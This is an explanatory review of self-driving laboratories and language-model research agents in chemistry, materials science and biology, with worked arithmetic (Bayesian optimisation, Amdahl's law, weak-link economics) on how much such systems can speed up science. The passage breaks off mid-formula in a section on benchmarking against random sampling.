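# Expert AI Systems and Autonomous Laboratories, 2025 to 2027: What They Achieve and Whether They Speed Up Science

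## What self-driving laboratories and expert AI systems are

A self-driving laboratory, also called an autonomous laboratory, is one in which software uses earlier results to choose the next experiment and machines carry it out. Researchers in chemistry, materials science and biology use these laboratories mostly to search for things such as the mixture that conducts electricity best or a compound that kills a parasite. An expert AI system does a specialist's research tasks, such as proposing hypotheses, designing experiments or interpreting data. Most now run on a language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text and answers in text or computer code.

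Since 2023, researchers have been combining expert AI systems with self-driving laboratories, hoping to make research faster. A language model plans the experiments and writes the instructions for the robots. Judging whether this speeds up research requires knowing roughly what happens in such a laboratory and how much of the work people still do.

### One experiment in three kinds of laboratory

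In experimental research, someone designs an experiment, makes the sample, tests it, analyses the result and then designs the next experiment. One pass through this cycle is called a round, and it may include many experiments run in parallel. A series of experiments towards one goal is called a campaign.

Some solar cells, for example, contain a thin film of spiro-OMeTAD, an organic material that carries positive charge. How easily charge moves through the film depends on how much of a cobalt salt the chemist mixes in and how long the film then bakes. No theory predicts the best combination well, so chemists look for it by trial and error, often for months. In *Self-driving laboratory for accelerated discovery of thin-film materials* (2019), MacLeod, Parlane and colleagues describe handing this search to Ada, a robot arm surrounded by instruments.

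In each round the software sets the ratio of cobalt salt to spiro-OMeTAD, anywhere from 0 to 1, and the baking time. The arm mixes an ink from stock solutions, drips it onto a spinning glass slide, holds the slide in a stream of hot air for the chosen time and lets it cool. It then carries the slide past a camera, a spectrometer and an electrical probe. The team was interested in hole mobility, the ease with which positive charge moves, but measuring it properly requires a complete multilayer device and takes far too long. They instead used what they call pseudomobility, which is the film's conductance divided by the share of light that the charged form of the material absorbs. Ada's software averages this value over seven spots and passes it to the planning program, which picks the next film without a person's involvement, making the process a closed loop.

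One film took about 20 minutes. Two separate campaigns of 35 films took under 30 hours each, lost one sample apiece and ended at the same recipe, roughly 0.4 molecules of cobalt salt per molecule of spiro-OMeTAD and 75 seconds of baking. (Thirty-five films at 20 minutes come to about 12 hours, so restocking and other pauses may have eaten up much of the rest.)

A chemist could run the same search by hand, or with robots that follow a fixed list. The work would then fall to different hands:

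| Step | Manual laboratory | Automated laboratory | Self-driving laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the goal and the allowed settings | Person | Person | Person |
| Design the next experiment | Person | Person | Software |
| Make the sample | Person | Machine | Machine |
| Test it | Person, with instruments | Machine | Machine |
| Analyse the result | Person | Person, usually after the whole run | Software, after each experiment or batch |
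| Restock and repair | Person | Person | Mostly a person |

Automation means that machines do the physical steps, while autonomy means that software decides which steps to do. Maxim Ziatdinov, a scientist at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States, says in PNNL's *Autonomy Accelerates Science on a National Scale* (2026) that "robots give you automation, but AI gives you autonomy." Many laboratories have had robots for decades. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) describes the typical case, in which a scientist sets up a sequence of steps, the machines run it, and the scientist analyses the results.

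A cloud laboratory, such as Emerald Cloud Lab in South San Francisco, is a central automated laboratory that runs experiments scientists order remotely through software. Human operators may still set up the experiments and carry plates between machines. Jessop-Fabre and Sonnenschein (2019), in *Improving Reproducibility in Synthetic Biology*, note that a cloud laboratory carries out a person's instructions. It becomes part of a self-driving laboratory only when someone connects a program that decides which experiments to order.

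Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Self-Driving Laboratory 2.0 for Chemistry and Materials Discovery*, list three parts of a self-driving laboratory: automated hardware, AI, and orchestration software that schedules the machines and stores the data. People do the rest. At Ada, they prepared the stock solutions, washed the slides, restocked the robot every seven samples and checked the photographs for defects afterwards. They also chose the material, the two settings and the stand-in measurement.

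### How Bayesian optimisation picks the next experiment

Ada's planning program uses Bayesian optimisation, a common method in self-driving laboratories. The obvious alternative is a grid search, which tests every combination of the chosen values. With ten values per setting, two settings require a manageable 100 films, but six require a million, which is too many to make.

Bayesian optimisation starts from a small amount of data. Ada picks the conditions for its first film at random because it has no earlier results. Other laboratories begin with a few experiments spread evenly over the allowed range.

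Next, the software fits a statistical model, very often a Gaussian process, to the results. For every untried recipe *x*, the model gives a predicted result μ(*x*) and an uncertainty σ(*x*). The assumption is that similar recipes give similar results, so the uncertainty is small near a tested recipe and grows with distance from it.

Then comes the rule for choosing. A simple rule scores every candidate as

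score(*x*) = μ(*x*) + κσ(*x*)

and takes the highest. The number κ sets how much uncertainty counts in a recipe's favour. Suppose the model predicts 10 ± 1 for one recipe and 8 ± 4 for another. With κ = 0 the software takes the recipe with the higher prediction, which specialists call exploitation. With κ = 1 the scores are 11 and 12, and it takes the uncertain recipe instead, which is exploration. Another popular rule, expected improvement, calculates the average of max(0, *f*(*x*) − best so far), where *f*(*x*) is the result the recipe might give. A recipe earns credit for how far it might beat the record and loses nothing for falling short. Ada's program alternates between choices that lean towards exploring and choices that lean towards exploiting.

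The robot runs the chosen experiment, the software adds the result to the data and refits the model, and the loop repeats until it reaches the target or the budget runs out. In one of Ada's campaigns, the early films clustered around a decent but inferior recipe, with about equal numbers of the two molecules and more than 200 seconds of baking. A program that always followed its best prediction could have stayed there, but the experiments chosen for exploration led the search away from it. Ada's software also works out the next recipe while the robot is still working on the current film. This saves about 30 minutes over 30 experiments, but presumably means that each choice leaves out the newest result.

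The usual claim is that the method finds the best settings in fewer trials than a grid or random search. *Bayesian Optimization of Spray Parameters for the Deposition of Ga2O3–Cu2O Heterojunctions* makes this claim too, but notes that most studies in materials science apply the method to computational problems rather than physical experiments. The method also needs many more trials as the number of settings grows, and it often produces only a winning recipe. *Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films* reports that many such searches do not show which settings mattered, which makes it hard to apply the results to another machine or material.

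Above all, an optimiser of this kind contains no chemistry. It can't add an ingredient that nobody put on its list.

### From hand-written rules to language models

Early AI researchers supplied the missing knowledge by hand. DENDRAL, which a Stanford team built in the 1960s and 1970s, worked out the structure of molecules from mass spectra, which record the weights of a molecule's fragments. The team wrote chemists' knowledge into the program as explicit rules, and the program searched for structures that fitted. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, calls it the world's first expert system. Into the 1980s and beyond, that term meant a narrow program that took a lot of work to extend but whose rules people could inspect one by one. A modern expert AI system gets its knowledge from training on text. It covers far more subjects but has no list of rules to check, and King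 notes that language models still produce false statements and invented references.

Unlike DENDRAL, which analysed data that people had collected, Adam ran its own experiments. This "robot scientist" went into service at Aberystwyth University in Wales at the end of 2005. It was used to identify which genes make certain enzymes that baker's yeast was known to have. To generate hypotheses, Adam's software looked up genes for the same enzyme in other organisms and found the most similar yeast genes. The robot then grew yeast strains that lacked a suspected gene, with and without selected nutrients, and compared their growth with that of normal yeast.

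Sparkes and colleagues, who built Adam, report 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. Adam's experiments confirmed 12 of the hypotheses. The team checked three of these by hand and found support for six more in the literature. They also report a mistake. Adam's experiments agreed with its prediction that a certain gene makes the enzyme glutaminase, but the gene makes part of a protein that regulates metabolism, which could produce the same growth pattern. Adam's model of yeast did not include that kind of regulation, so this explanation was not among its hypotheses, and more experiments of the same sort would not have helped much.

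Adam's successor Eve, which its makers reported in 2015, searched for drugs. It used statistics and machine learning to choose which compounds in a library to test, rather than screening them all. *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* recounts that Eve identified an anticancer compound with potential activity against malaria. King draws a useful distinction between the two robots, though he worked on both and has a stake in their legacy. He sees Adam as the forerunner of systems that reason about hypotheses and Eve as the forerunner of today's self-driving laboratories.

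Materials science came later, partly because robots handle powders and thick slurries badly. The earliest example in *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery* (Brown, Soni and colleagues, 2026) is ARES (2016), which grew carbon nanotubes. Ada and a mobile robot followed in 2020. The robot moved between instruments in an ordinary laboratory and did 688 experiments in eight days. A-Lab, which makes inorganic powders, followed in 2023. In most of these laboratories, as in Eve, an optimiser searched a range of options that people had defined.

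Language models allowed these systems to use written knowledge again. In *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues (2023) built Coscientist around OpenAI's GPT-4 and gave it four commands: search the web, run a calculation, read an instrument's manual, and run an experiment. The team asked it to carry out two standard reactions that use palladium to join carbon atoms. Coscientist looked up the conditions, worked out the volumes and wrote a program for a pipetting robot. The program failed because it contained a wrong command for a heating module released after GPT-4's training data ended. Coscientist consulted the manual and corrected the program, the robot ran it, and chemical analysis found the intended product of both reactions. People carried the plates between machines. *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox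 and colleagues, 2024) describes ChemCrow, which gave GPT-4 access to 18 chemistry tools and used them to plan and execute the syntheses of an insect repellent and three catalysts.

Boiko and colleagues also had Coscientist write code for a chromatograph, an instrument that separates mixtures, at Emerald Cloud Lab. The code ran, but an air bubble entered the instrument with the sample, which the team took as a sign that cloud laboratories need automatic quality checks.

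### What a language model adds and what it lacks

A language-model agent is a language model that can use tools and act in several steps. It can read literature, write instrument code and propose ingredients. Can it also replace the optimiser?

Two comparisons of language models with classical optimisers seem to conflict. Boiko and colleagues gave GPT-4 20 tries to pick reaction conditions from published tables of results, and it found better yields than standard Bayesian optimisation did. They could not tell whether GPT-4 had seen those tables in training. In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) ran a stricter test on genetic and molecular tasks by replacing the true results with randomly shuffled ones. The agents did no worse, so any success they had came from what the models had already learned and not from the experiments. Classical optimisers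 consistently beat the agents.

Newer models do better, at least when measurements are exact. *Expert-Guided Bayesian Optimization for Sustainable Protein Design* (Thomas, Zaverdinos and colleagues, 2026) compares a language model working alone with a hybrid, in which the model picks the ingredients and Bayesian optimisation sets the amounts. In each of 24 computer tasks, a plant-based recipe has to match the nutrients of an animal product, and each task allows ten batches of three recipes. With exact measurements, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon did as well alone as in the hybrid. With random error added, Claude Opus 4.7 alone ended at an average distance of 0.68 from the target, against 0.48 for the hybrid. GPT-6.1 Sol alone also did clearly worse than the hybrid, while Gemini's deficit was small enough to be due to chance. The results with random error are the relevant ones here, because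 real laboratory measurements also contain it.

When Thomas and colleagues let three of the agents write and run code, none ran a Bayesian optimisation loop, which was the right tool, even when told that the software was installed. In 100 of 168 runs, the agents fitted no model to the data. *Explore or Confirm?* (2026) reports that when measurements are noisy, agents divide them badly between trying new conditions and repeating old ones.

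The hybrid has a simple logic. Its shortfall from the best possible recipe is the sum of two gaps:

(best possible − best possible with the chosen ingredients) + (best possible with the chosen ingredients − best found)

Choosing the wrong ingredients causes the gap on the left, and no optimiser can close it afterwards. If a good recipe needs *k* particular ingredients and the expert includes each with probability *p*, the chance of including them all is *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. For six ingredients, that is 53% when *p* = 0.9 and about 1 in 16,000 when *p* = 0.2. The odds improve if several different sets of ingredients would work. In a simulation with 200 variables, six of which mattered, a simulated expert with *p* = 0.9 did almost as well as perfect guidance, while one with *p* = 0.2 did worse than random search.

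Thomas and colleagues then tried the hybrid on a real plant-based yoghurt. A food company's agent chose seven ingredients from a database of about 88,000, and a panel of five trained tasters scored each recipe for consistency, creaminess, tanginess and uniformity. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the agent's first recipe scored 0.767. Ten rounds of three recipes raised the score to 0.992. A professional food scientist who started from the same recipe and also had ten rounds and about 40 hours reached 0.867.

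Two thirds of the gain came before the Bayesian optimiser had chosen anything. The first batch, spread evenly over the possible amounts of the seven ingredients, already contained a recipe that scored 0.917. The comparison is also weak evidence for the optimiser because it involved only one scientist, who was new to plant-based dairy and chose to make one recipe per round. In addition, the best of 30 single tastings tends to be higher by chance than the best of ten. The comparison does support the value of a good ingredient list and of working in batches.

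An agent can also steer an optimiser while it runs. In *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch*, Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues (2026) found that such an agent made better early choices when it had a plain-language description of the problem that contained real knowledge. On a harder test, the weakest model they tried used the optimiser poorly.

### Levels of autonomy

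Since people and software can share the work in so many ways, several authors have proposed scales. King's has six levels and describes how much people intervene:

| Level | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Calculations and searches on request | Everything else |
| 1: task | One bounded task, such as analysing data | Define the task, interpret the result |
| 2: workflow | Several linked tasks; may propose experiments | Select, approve, pass information along |
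| 3: closed loop | Chooses, runs and analyses experiments on a fixed question | Set the goal, the allowed actions and the limits |
| 4: research programme | Forms its own sub-questions and hypotheses in a broad field | Set high-level goals, resources and review points |
| 5: open-ended | Finds important problems, invents concepts and methods | Take no part in the discovery itself |

Ada fits level 3. Coscientist's palladium reactions arguably belong at level 2, since the system ran the experiments it had planned but did not use the results to choose another. King knows of no system with the open-ended autonomy of a first-rate scientist; current systems rarely decide which problems matter.

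Other scales rate the same machines differently. *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (2026) uses five levels modelled on those for self-driving cars and puts Adam, Ada and A-Lab at level four. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) puts A-Lab at level five, full autonomy. A laboratory's level therefore means little without the name of the scale, and knowing which decisions people still made is more informative. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) adds the sensible condition that a plan from a language model is not autonomy until the system can act on it, take in the results and recover from errors. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) reserves the term "dark laboratory" for a laboratory that keeps running and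 handles its own faults, and describes robust recovery as still immature.

A system's level also does not measure the quality or speed of its work. King stresses that a level 3 system may make an important discovery while a level 5 system produces trivial or wrong work.

### Three meanings of "faster"

Calling a self-driving laboratory "faster" may mean that it needs fewer experiments to reach a target. Researchers express this as an acceleration factor, the number of experiments a reference method needs divided by the number the tested method needs. "Faster" may also mean that the laboratory has a shorter cycle time, which is the calendar time one round takes from design to analysis, or that someone gets a usable result sooner.

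A laboratory can do well on one of these measures and poorly on another. Adam could start up to 1,000 experiments a day, but a typical experiment ran for four days because yeast takes time to grow. A follow-up that depended on the result had to wait those four days, however many other experiments were running. Brown and colleagues warn designers that the benefit of the closed loop disappears if any single step takes too long. In the yoghurt trial, the hybrid ended with better yoghurt than the food scientist, but it used three times as many recipes over the same number of rounds and about the same number of hours.

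Lee and colleagues propose to judge self-driving laboratories by the number of experiments per unit of time, the information gained from each, and the efficiency with which data turn into knowledge. All of these describe the laboratory's own output, which can arrive long before anyone can use the result, as Ada shows. Its campaigns took a day or so, whereas the manual search often takes months. They produced a recipe for one film, evaluated by a stand-in measurement, and MacLeod and colleagues left complete multilayer devices for the next stage of the work. They also write that finding and optimising a commercially viable material for clean energy typically takes more than a decade. Ada's thirty-hour search can shorten that decade by no more than the time people would have spent looking for the recipe.

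## How much faster a research cycle can get in theory

Ada's campaigns were short compared with the project they belonged to. Something similar can happen inside a single campaign, when a machine makes one step very fast and the other steps take as long as before. A simple formula shows how much this matters. The calendar time of a campaign is

total time = set-up + rounds × (design + preparation + waiting + measurement + analysis) + repairs

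where

rounds = experiments ÷ experiments per round

Set-up is the work done before the first round, such as installing instruments and writing software. Waiting is the time a reaction needs to run or cells need to grow, and repairs are the stoppages when something breaks. The sum in brackets is the cycle time. The formula assumes that each step starts when the last one ends. If two steps overlap, as when Ada's software chose the next recipe while the robot was making the current film, only the longer one counts toward the cycle time.

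AI that designs experiments faster shortens the design step in each round of experiments. An optimiser that needs fewer experiments can reduce the number of rounds, which saves time on every step.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose that a share *f* of the total time goes to steps that AI can speed up, and that AI does them *s* times as fast. The campaign then takes (1 − *f*) + *f*/*s* of its old time, so

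speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

As *s* grows, *f*/*s* shrinks towards zero, and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − *f*) however good the AI becomes. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a whole program runs when only part of it speeds up.

The table uses an invented cell biology campaign that takes people 12 rounds of ten days each. Each round has three days of thinking (design and analysis), two of handling (preparation and measurement) and five of waiting for cells to grow. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it, except that the last row shares out the set-up time.

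| Change | Calculation | Days | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 × (3 + 2 + 5) | 120 | 1 |
| Thinking takes no time | 12 × (0 + 2 + 5) | 84 | 1.4 |
| Handling takes half a day | 12 × (0 + 0.5 + 5) | 66 | 1.8 |
| Two rounds are enough | 2 × 5.5 | 11 | 10.9 |
| The laboratory needs 60 days of set-up | 60 + 11 | 71 | 1.7 |
| Ten campaigns share the set-up | 6 + 11 | 17 | 7.1 |

In the example, thinking takes up 30% of the cycle, so even instant thinking would make the cycle only 1/0.7, or 1.43, times as fast. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, expects powerful AI to work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though he adds in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the response time of the physical world may limit it. Thinking 10 times as fast would already make the example cycle 1.37 times as fast, and thinking 100 times as fast would raise that to 1.42.

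Cutting the number of rounds saves so much time because it removes whole waits. If people still did all the thinking and handling but needed only two rounds, they would finish in 20 days, six times as fast as before. Two rounds is a generous assumption, and a measured reduction in experiments doesn't always mean proportionally fewer rounds. A campaign of 96 experiments, run eight at a time, takes 12 rounds. If better software cut this to 48 experiments but the new machine ran only four at a time, the campaign would still take 12 rounds.

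The speed-up of 7.1 is also an average over ten campaigns. The first campaign still ends on day 71, and the average falls to 17 days only if the laboratory has nine more campaigns that suit the same equipment. Ten days of repairs per campaign would lower the speed-up further, to 4.4.

### Amodei's case for compressing decades of biology

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei suggests considering the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a task and how soon. Research can be limited by things other than intelligence, just as an air force can have enough pilots but too few planes. In biology, cultures take days or weeks to grow, animal experiments take months and human studies often take years. Clean data that isolate one effect are scarce. Living systems are also so interconnected that it is hard to change one part and predict the result.

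Amodei nevertheless expects powerful AI to bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, roughly a tenfold acceleration. He estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new technique for measuring or altering living things. He thinks these discoveries could come ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. A small number of people make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that success depends on skill rather than luck in a long search. Some could have come much earlier. Biologists have known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Amodei also thinks many of these discoveries, perhaps most, don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them at the same time.

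In terms of the formula, he claims that the long delays before great discoveries are mostly design time. The experiments could have started sooner, but nobody had the idea or nobody would support it. If he is right, *f* is large and so is the possible speed-up.

CRISPR supports this only in part. Biologists noticed the repeated DNA sequences in the 1980s, but experiments did not show until 2007 that they help bacteria resist viruses, so some of the 25 years went into learning what the sequences do. The argument also relies on successes, which are easy to pick out in hindsight. At the time, a researcher or an AI would have had to distinguish the promising idea from all the neglected ones that led nowhere, presumably by running experiments.

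Amodei's explanation of why he doesn't predict a hundredfold acceleration fits the formula best. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, although both mean at least a century of progress per year. His reason is that experiments take a certain time and that researchers must repeat them an "irreducible" number of times to learn what they can't deduce. If a discovery needs eight rounds of six weeks, it takes 48 weeks, and a second discovery of the same size that builds on it arrives after almost two years. Running more projects in parallel increases the number of discoveries per year without shortening either wait.

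Some readers think he concedes too much. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter sees no argument that AI will stop near the level of the best humans. Another suggests that human-like robots could speed up real-life experiments at least tenfold compared with working through people. In the invented campaign, making handling ten times as fast shortens a ten-day round to 8.2 days. Robots could save much more time by running many more experiments at once, if the experiments don't depend on each other's results.

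### The economists' weak links

Economists have a more general version of Amdahl's law. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat production as a set of tasks that are all essential. If *Y*<sub>*i*</sub> is the output of task *i*, total output is

*Y* = (Σ *Y*<sub>*i*</sub><sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>)<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>, with σ < 1

The number σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, the scarcest task limits total output. Even if every other task had infinite output, total output would only equal the output of that task, which Jones and Tonetti call a weak link.

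With σ = ½, the formula becomes *Y* = 1/(1/*Y*<sub>1</sub> + 1/*Y*<sub>2</sub> + …), which is one divided by the cycle time. In the invented campaign, thinking alone would allow a third of a round per day, handling half a round and waiting a fifth. Together they allow 1/(3 + 2 + 5), or a tenth of a round per day. If thinking and handling took no time, the laboratory would still complete only a fifth of a round per day.

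Jones and Tonetti apply this to the whole US economy, including the production of new ideas. They calculate that 87% of the productivity growth from 1950 to 2023 would not have happened if businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, even with the machines for already automated tasks improving as they did. In their projections, growth speeds up, but slowly. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the entire economy comes to behave like the computer industry, growth explodes around 2060, once the last weak links are gone. These numbers are preliminary. Jones and Tonetti used a ChatGPT research tool to establish which tasks firms automated and when, and they call that measurement "heroic".

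The weak links in their projections are tasks that people do. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones gives the example that computers invert matrices very quickly, but humans must still decide which hypothesis to test. That example is quickly becoming outdated, since language models now propose hypotheses too. Incubation is a harder weak link to remove because replacing the biologist does not make the cells grow faster.

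Another economist, Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies the idea to individual research fields and puts numbers on Amodei's "marginal returns". Equipment, materials, buildings and other non-labour inputs make up about a third of research spending. In his main example, if all of them became infinitely productive, a fixed budget would buy progress 2.25 times as fast. Amdahl's law alone gives 1/(1 − ⅓), or 1.5. The other factor of 1.5 comes from spending the entire budget on the tasks that people do. If AI can improve only half of these inputs, because it can't replace equipment such as particle accelerators, the gain falls to 1.44 times, or 1.2 × 1.2. The second factor in each case applies only if more money can relieve the bottleneck. A laboratory can hire more technicians, but spending more won't make cells divide faster, so Amdahl's law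 alone probably gives a better estimate where research is limited by waiting.

For a tenfold acceleration, AI must also take over human tasks, about half of them in the same example, however capable it is. If it takes over 80%, a tenfold rise in machine productivity is enough. The speedup therefore depends mostly on how many of the tasks AI can do.

All this depends on how strongly slow tasks hold back the rest. Benjamin Jones cites an earlier study of hundreds of scientific fields, which estimated that the typical field is close to his main example, but that study varied the people on research teams, not the machines. As everyday evidence, he notes that inverting the matrix for one large statistical analysis would take him a lifetime by hand and takes his computer a minute, yet economics has not sped up to match.

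The objections mostly concern timing. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, against 13% in Charles Jones's fastest scenario, because the blogger expects automation to come sooner. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously economists take bottlenecks. In Jones and Tonetti's model, people can get past a bottleneck by inventing a new procedure for an old task, as when farmers went from digging by hand to ploughing with an ox and then a tractor. The equivalent in biology would be replacing a slow test in animals with a quick one in a dish. Amodei expects AI to find such substitutes over time, so he and the economists disagree less about the arithmetic than about how soon faster procedures will replace the slow ones.

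### Ways around the slow steps

A laboratory can finish a campaign in fewer rounds by running more experiments in each. If a robot can handle 48 experiments at a time instead of eight, a campaign of 96 takes two rounds instead of 12. But the results can't be used to choose other experiments in the same round, so the campaign may need more experiments in total. When each result decides the next step, a laboratory could start every possible follow-up in advance. With four possible follow-ups each time, saving one wait takes four experiments instead of one. Saving five waits takes 4<sup>5</sup>, or 1,024, experiments at the last step alone. Looking one or two rounds ahead may be worth the extra experiments, but almost no wet lab could look ten rounds ahead.

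Simulation could remove some experiments. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose laboratories that check hypotheses virtually before testing them in the wet lab. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei expects AI to soon replace some slow steps in drug testing, such as toxicity tests in several animal species, and urges regulators to work out now what evidence they would accept. Replacing experiments would get around the limit set by Amdahl's law, because it shortens the part of the process that faster thinking doesn't. However, the saving depends on how accurate the simulation is, which only real experiments can establish. A poor simulation rejects good candidates and passes bad ones.

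The remaining option is to choose better experiments. Amodei mentions in a footnote that AI could learn more from a first round of experiments, so that the second can focus on the key questions. *Embodied Science Agents* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotic laboratory that looked for good conditions for removing a dye from wastewater among more than 200 million possible combinations. After 15 rounds, the share of light passing through the treated water had risen from 82% to 99.7%, which means that 98.5% less dye was left in it. The number of rounds therefore need not grow with the number of possibilities. But without a comparison, it is hard to tell how much the system's choice of experiments helped, because a chemist or a random search might also have found good conditions quickly.

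Choosing a better test can matter even more than choosing better candidates. A reader's comment at AI Snake Oil, a newsletter about the limits of AI, recounts an argument from drug research about predictive validity, the correlation between a candidate's score in a test and its true effect. Raising this from 0.4 to 0.5 can be worth as much as running 40 times as many tests. That sounds implausible, but the statistics of picking a winner explain it. If scores and effects both follow bell curves, then

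expected effect of the winner = predictive validity × expected top score

where both the effect and the score are in standard deviations above the average. The expected top score is about 2.5 among 100 candidates and 3.9 among 10,000. A hundred times as many tests therefore improve the winner by only about half, while better validity improves it in direct proportion. A self-driving laboratory that runs thousands of poor tests may gain less than one that spends a month developing a good one.

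### Why mathematics is a poor guide to biology

Given the formula, AI's rapid progress in mathematics may not carry over to biology. A round of research in mathematics involves almost no preparation, waiting or measurement, so *f* is close to 1 and faster thinking leads almost directly to faster results. Benjamin Jones likewise contrasts pure mathematics and software, where extreme intelligence could multiply progress enormously, with drug development and particle physics, where experiments make up much of the work.

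The other difference is how easily a candidate solution can be checked. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik and colleagues (2026) point out that in mathematics and program search, a computer can often check a candidate as soon as it appears, at negligible cost. An AI can therefore generate huge numbers of candidates and keep the ones that pass. In biomedicine, they write, each test is slow, costly and only partly informative.

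When few candidates work, a partly informative test can pass more bad ones than good ones. Imagine 1,000 candidate drugs, of which ten work, and a test that detects 90% of the working ones but also passes 5% of the rest. It will pass nine good candidates and about 50 bad ones, so only 15% of the apparent successes are real. A second, independent test of the same quality raises that to 77%, but adds another round of waiting. If AI proposes 10,000 candidates of the same average quality, the laboratory has nearly 600 apparent successes to follow up instead of 59. In mathematics, a sound proof checker passes practically no false proofs, so extra wrong attempts use only computing time.

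Noise also makes each experiment more expensive. Random error in an average falls with the square root of the number of measurements, so halving it takes four times as many samples. A laboratory can often run these side by side, which takes more money and space rather than more time. But adding samples to a batch doesn't reduce an error they all share, such as one caused by a bad bottle of growth medium, so the laboratory has to wait for another batch.

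Even in biology, some tasks resemble mathematics. A program that predicts a protein's shape can train on thousands of known structures and have its predictions scored immediately. AlphaFold is the best-known program of this kind. Benjamin Jones uses it as an example of a huge gain on an important task that has not by itself sped up drug design very much.

### Whether more results mean more progress

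In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), the Princeton University computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the assumption, used in the calculations so far, that a finished campaign is a gain for science. They note that the number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the available measures, stayed constant or slowed. For example, 90% of the discoveries that won a Nobel Prize in 1970 had appeared in the previous 20 years, compared with 50% in 2015. They compare using AI to produce more research with adding lanes to a motorway when a toll booth is causing the jam.

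Amdahl's law also applies to science as a whole, because the steps that AI doesn't speed up limit overall progress. Scientists can read only so many papers, and Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that a flood of new ones makes them fall back on work that is already well known. Scientists also advance their careers by publishing. Narayanan and Kapoor's *Response to ASAP Request for Information* (2025) cites a finding that researchers who adopt AI publish 67% more papers, while research that uses AI shifts towards problems that already have plenty of data.

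Errors can also cancel out gains in speed. Researchers have found flaws in more than 600 papers that used machine learning, across 30 fields. If a laboratory produces results twice as fast but the share that others can rely on halves, it produces no more reliable results than before. It may even do harm, because other laboratories waste rounds of research building on the wrong results, while the first laboratory's own records still show a twofold speed-up.

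Newer figures fit part of this argument. In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, Brand (2026) found that the number of papers on the preprint server arXiv has grown fastest in AI. Judging by their figures, tables and theorems, papers do not seem to contain more results than before. None of these counts can show whether the results have become more important.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that all their measures of progress have flaws and that researchers are far from agreeing on why progress has slowed. The flood of papers may not be to blame if, for instance, the easy discoveries are gone, though they think that explains at most part of the slowdown. A commenter on a repost of their essay on the Effective Altruism Forum objects that it concerns AI much like the language models of July 2025, whereas AI leaders who predict rapid progress mean very different future systems. That is a fair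 objection where forecasts are concerned, but more capable AI would not automatically change how universities hire or how many papers a scientist can read.

Their argument also applies to some self-driving laboratories more than others. The Biologist's *AI won't fix a broken system* raises many of the same concerns but accepts that AI systems built for specific problems have already advanced protein biology and nuclear fusion. A laboratory searching for a better battery material can measure whether the battery holds more charge. But someone still has to check a claim about how a cell works, and faster laboratories will produce many more such claims.

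## Measured savings in the number of experiments

To measure how many experiments planning software saves, researchers run two campaigns on the same problem. The software chooses the experiments in one campaign, and a reference method chooses them in the other, often by picking recipes at random. The researchers then compare the best result each campaign has found so far.

### Acceleration and enhancement factors

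In symbols, the acceleration factor is

acceleration factor = *n*<sub>reference</sub> / *n*<sub>tested</sub>

Each *n* is the number of experiments a campaign has done when it first reaches a chosen target. If random picking takes 40 experiments and the software takes 20, the factor is 2. The enhancement factor compares the best results, *y*, after the same number of experiments:

enhancement factor = *y*<sub>tested</sub>(*n*) / *y*<sub>reference</sub>(*n*)

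A method can score high on one of these measures and only modestly on the other. Dave, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous optimization of non-aqueous Li-ion battery electrolytes*, simulated campaigns for Clio, a robot that looks for battery electrolytes with high conductivity. Bayesian optimisation needed about a tenth as many experiments as random sampling to find the best mixture, and about a sixth as many to get within 1.5% of it. For targets below 95% of the best conductivity, it saved almost nothing, because so many mixtures conduct nearly as well that random sampling soon finds one. The enhancement factor never exceeded 1.05. The tenfold saving therefore matters only to someone who needs the last few per cent of conductivity.

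Sometimes the reference campaign never reaches the target. Researchers must then extend it or settle for a lower bound on the savings, as MacLeod and colleagues, who built Ada, explain in *A self-driving laboratory advances the Pareto front for material properties* (2022).

### What random sampling achieves

Random sampling is a popular baseline partly because its progress is easy to calculate. In *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (2025), a review of such comparisons, Adesiji, Wang and colleagues give the formula

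½ = *F*(*y*)<sup>*n*</sup>

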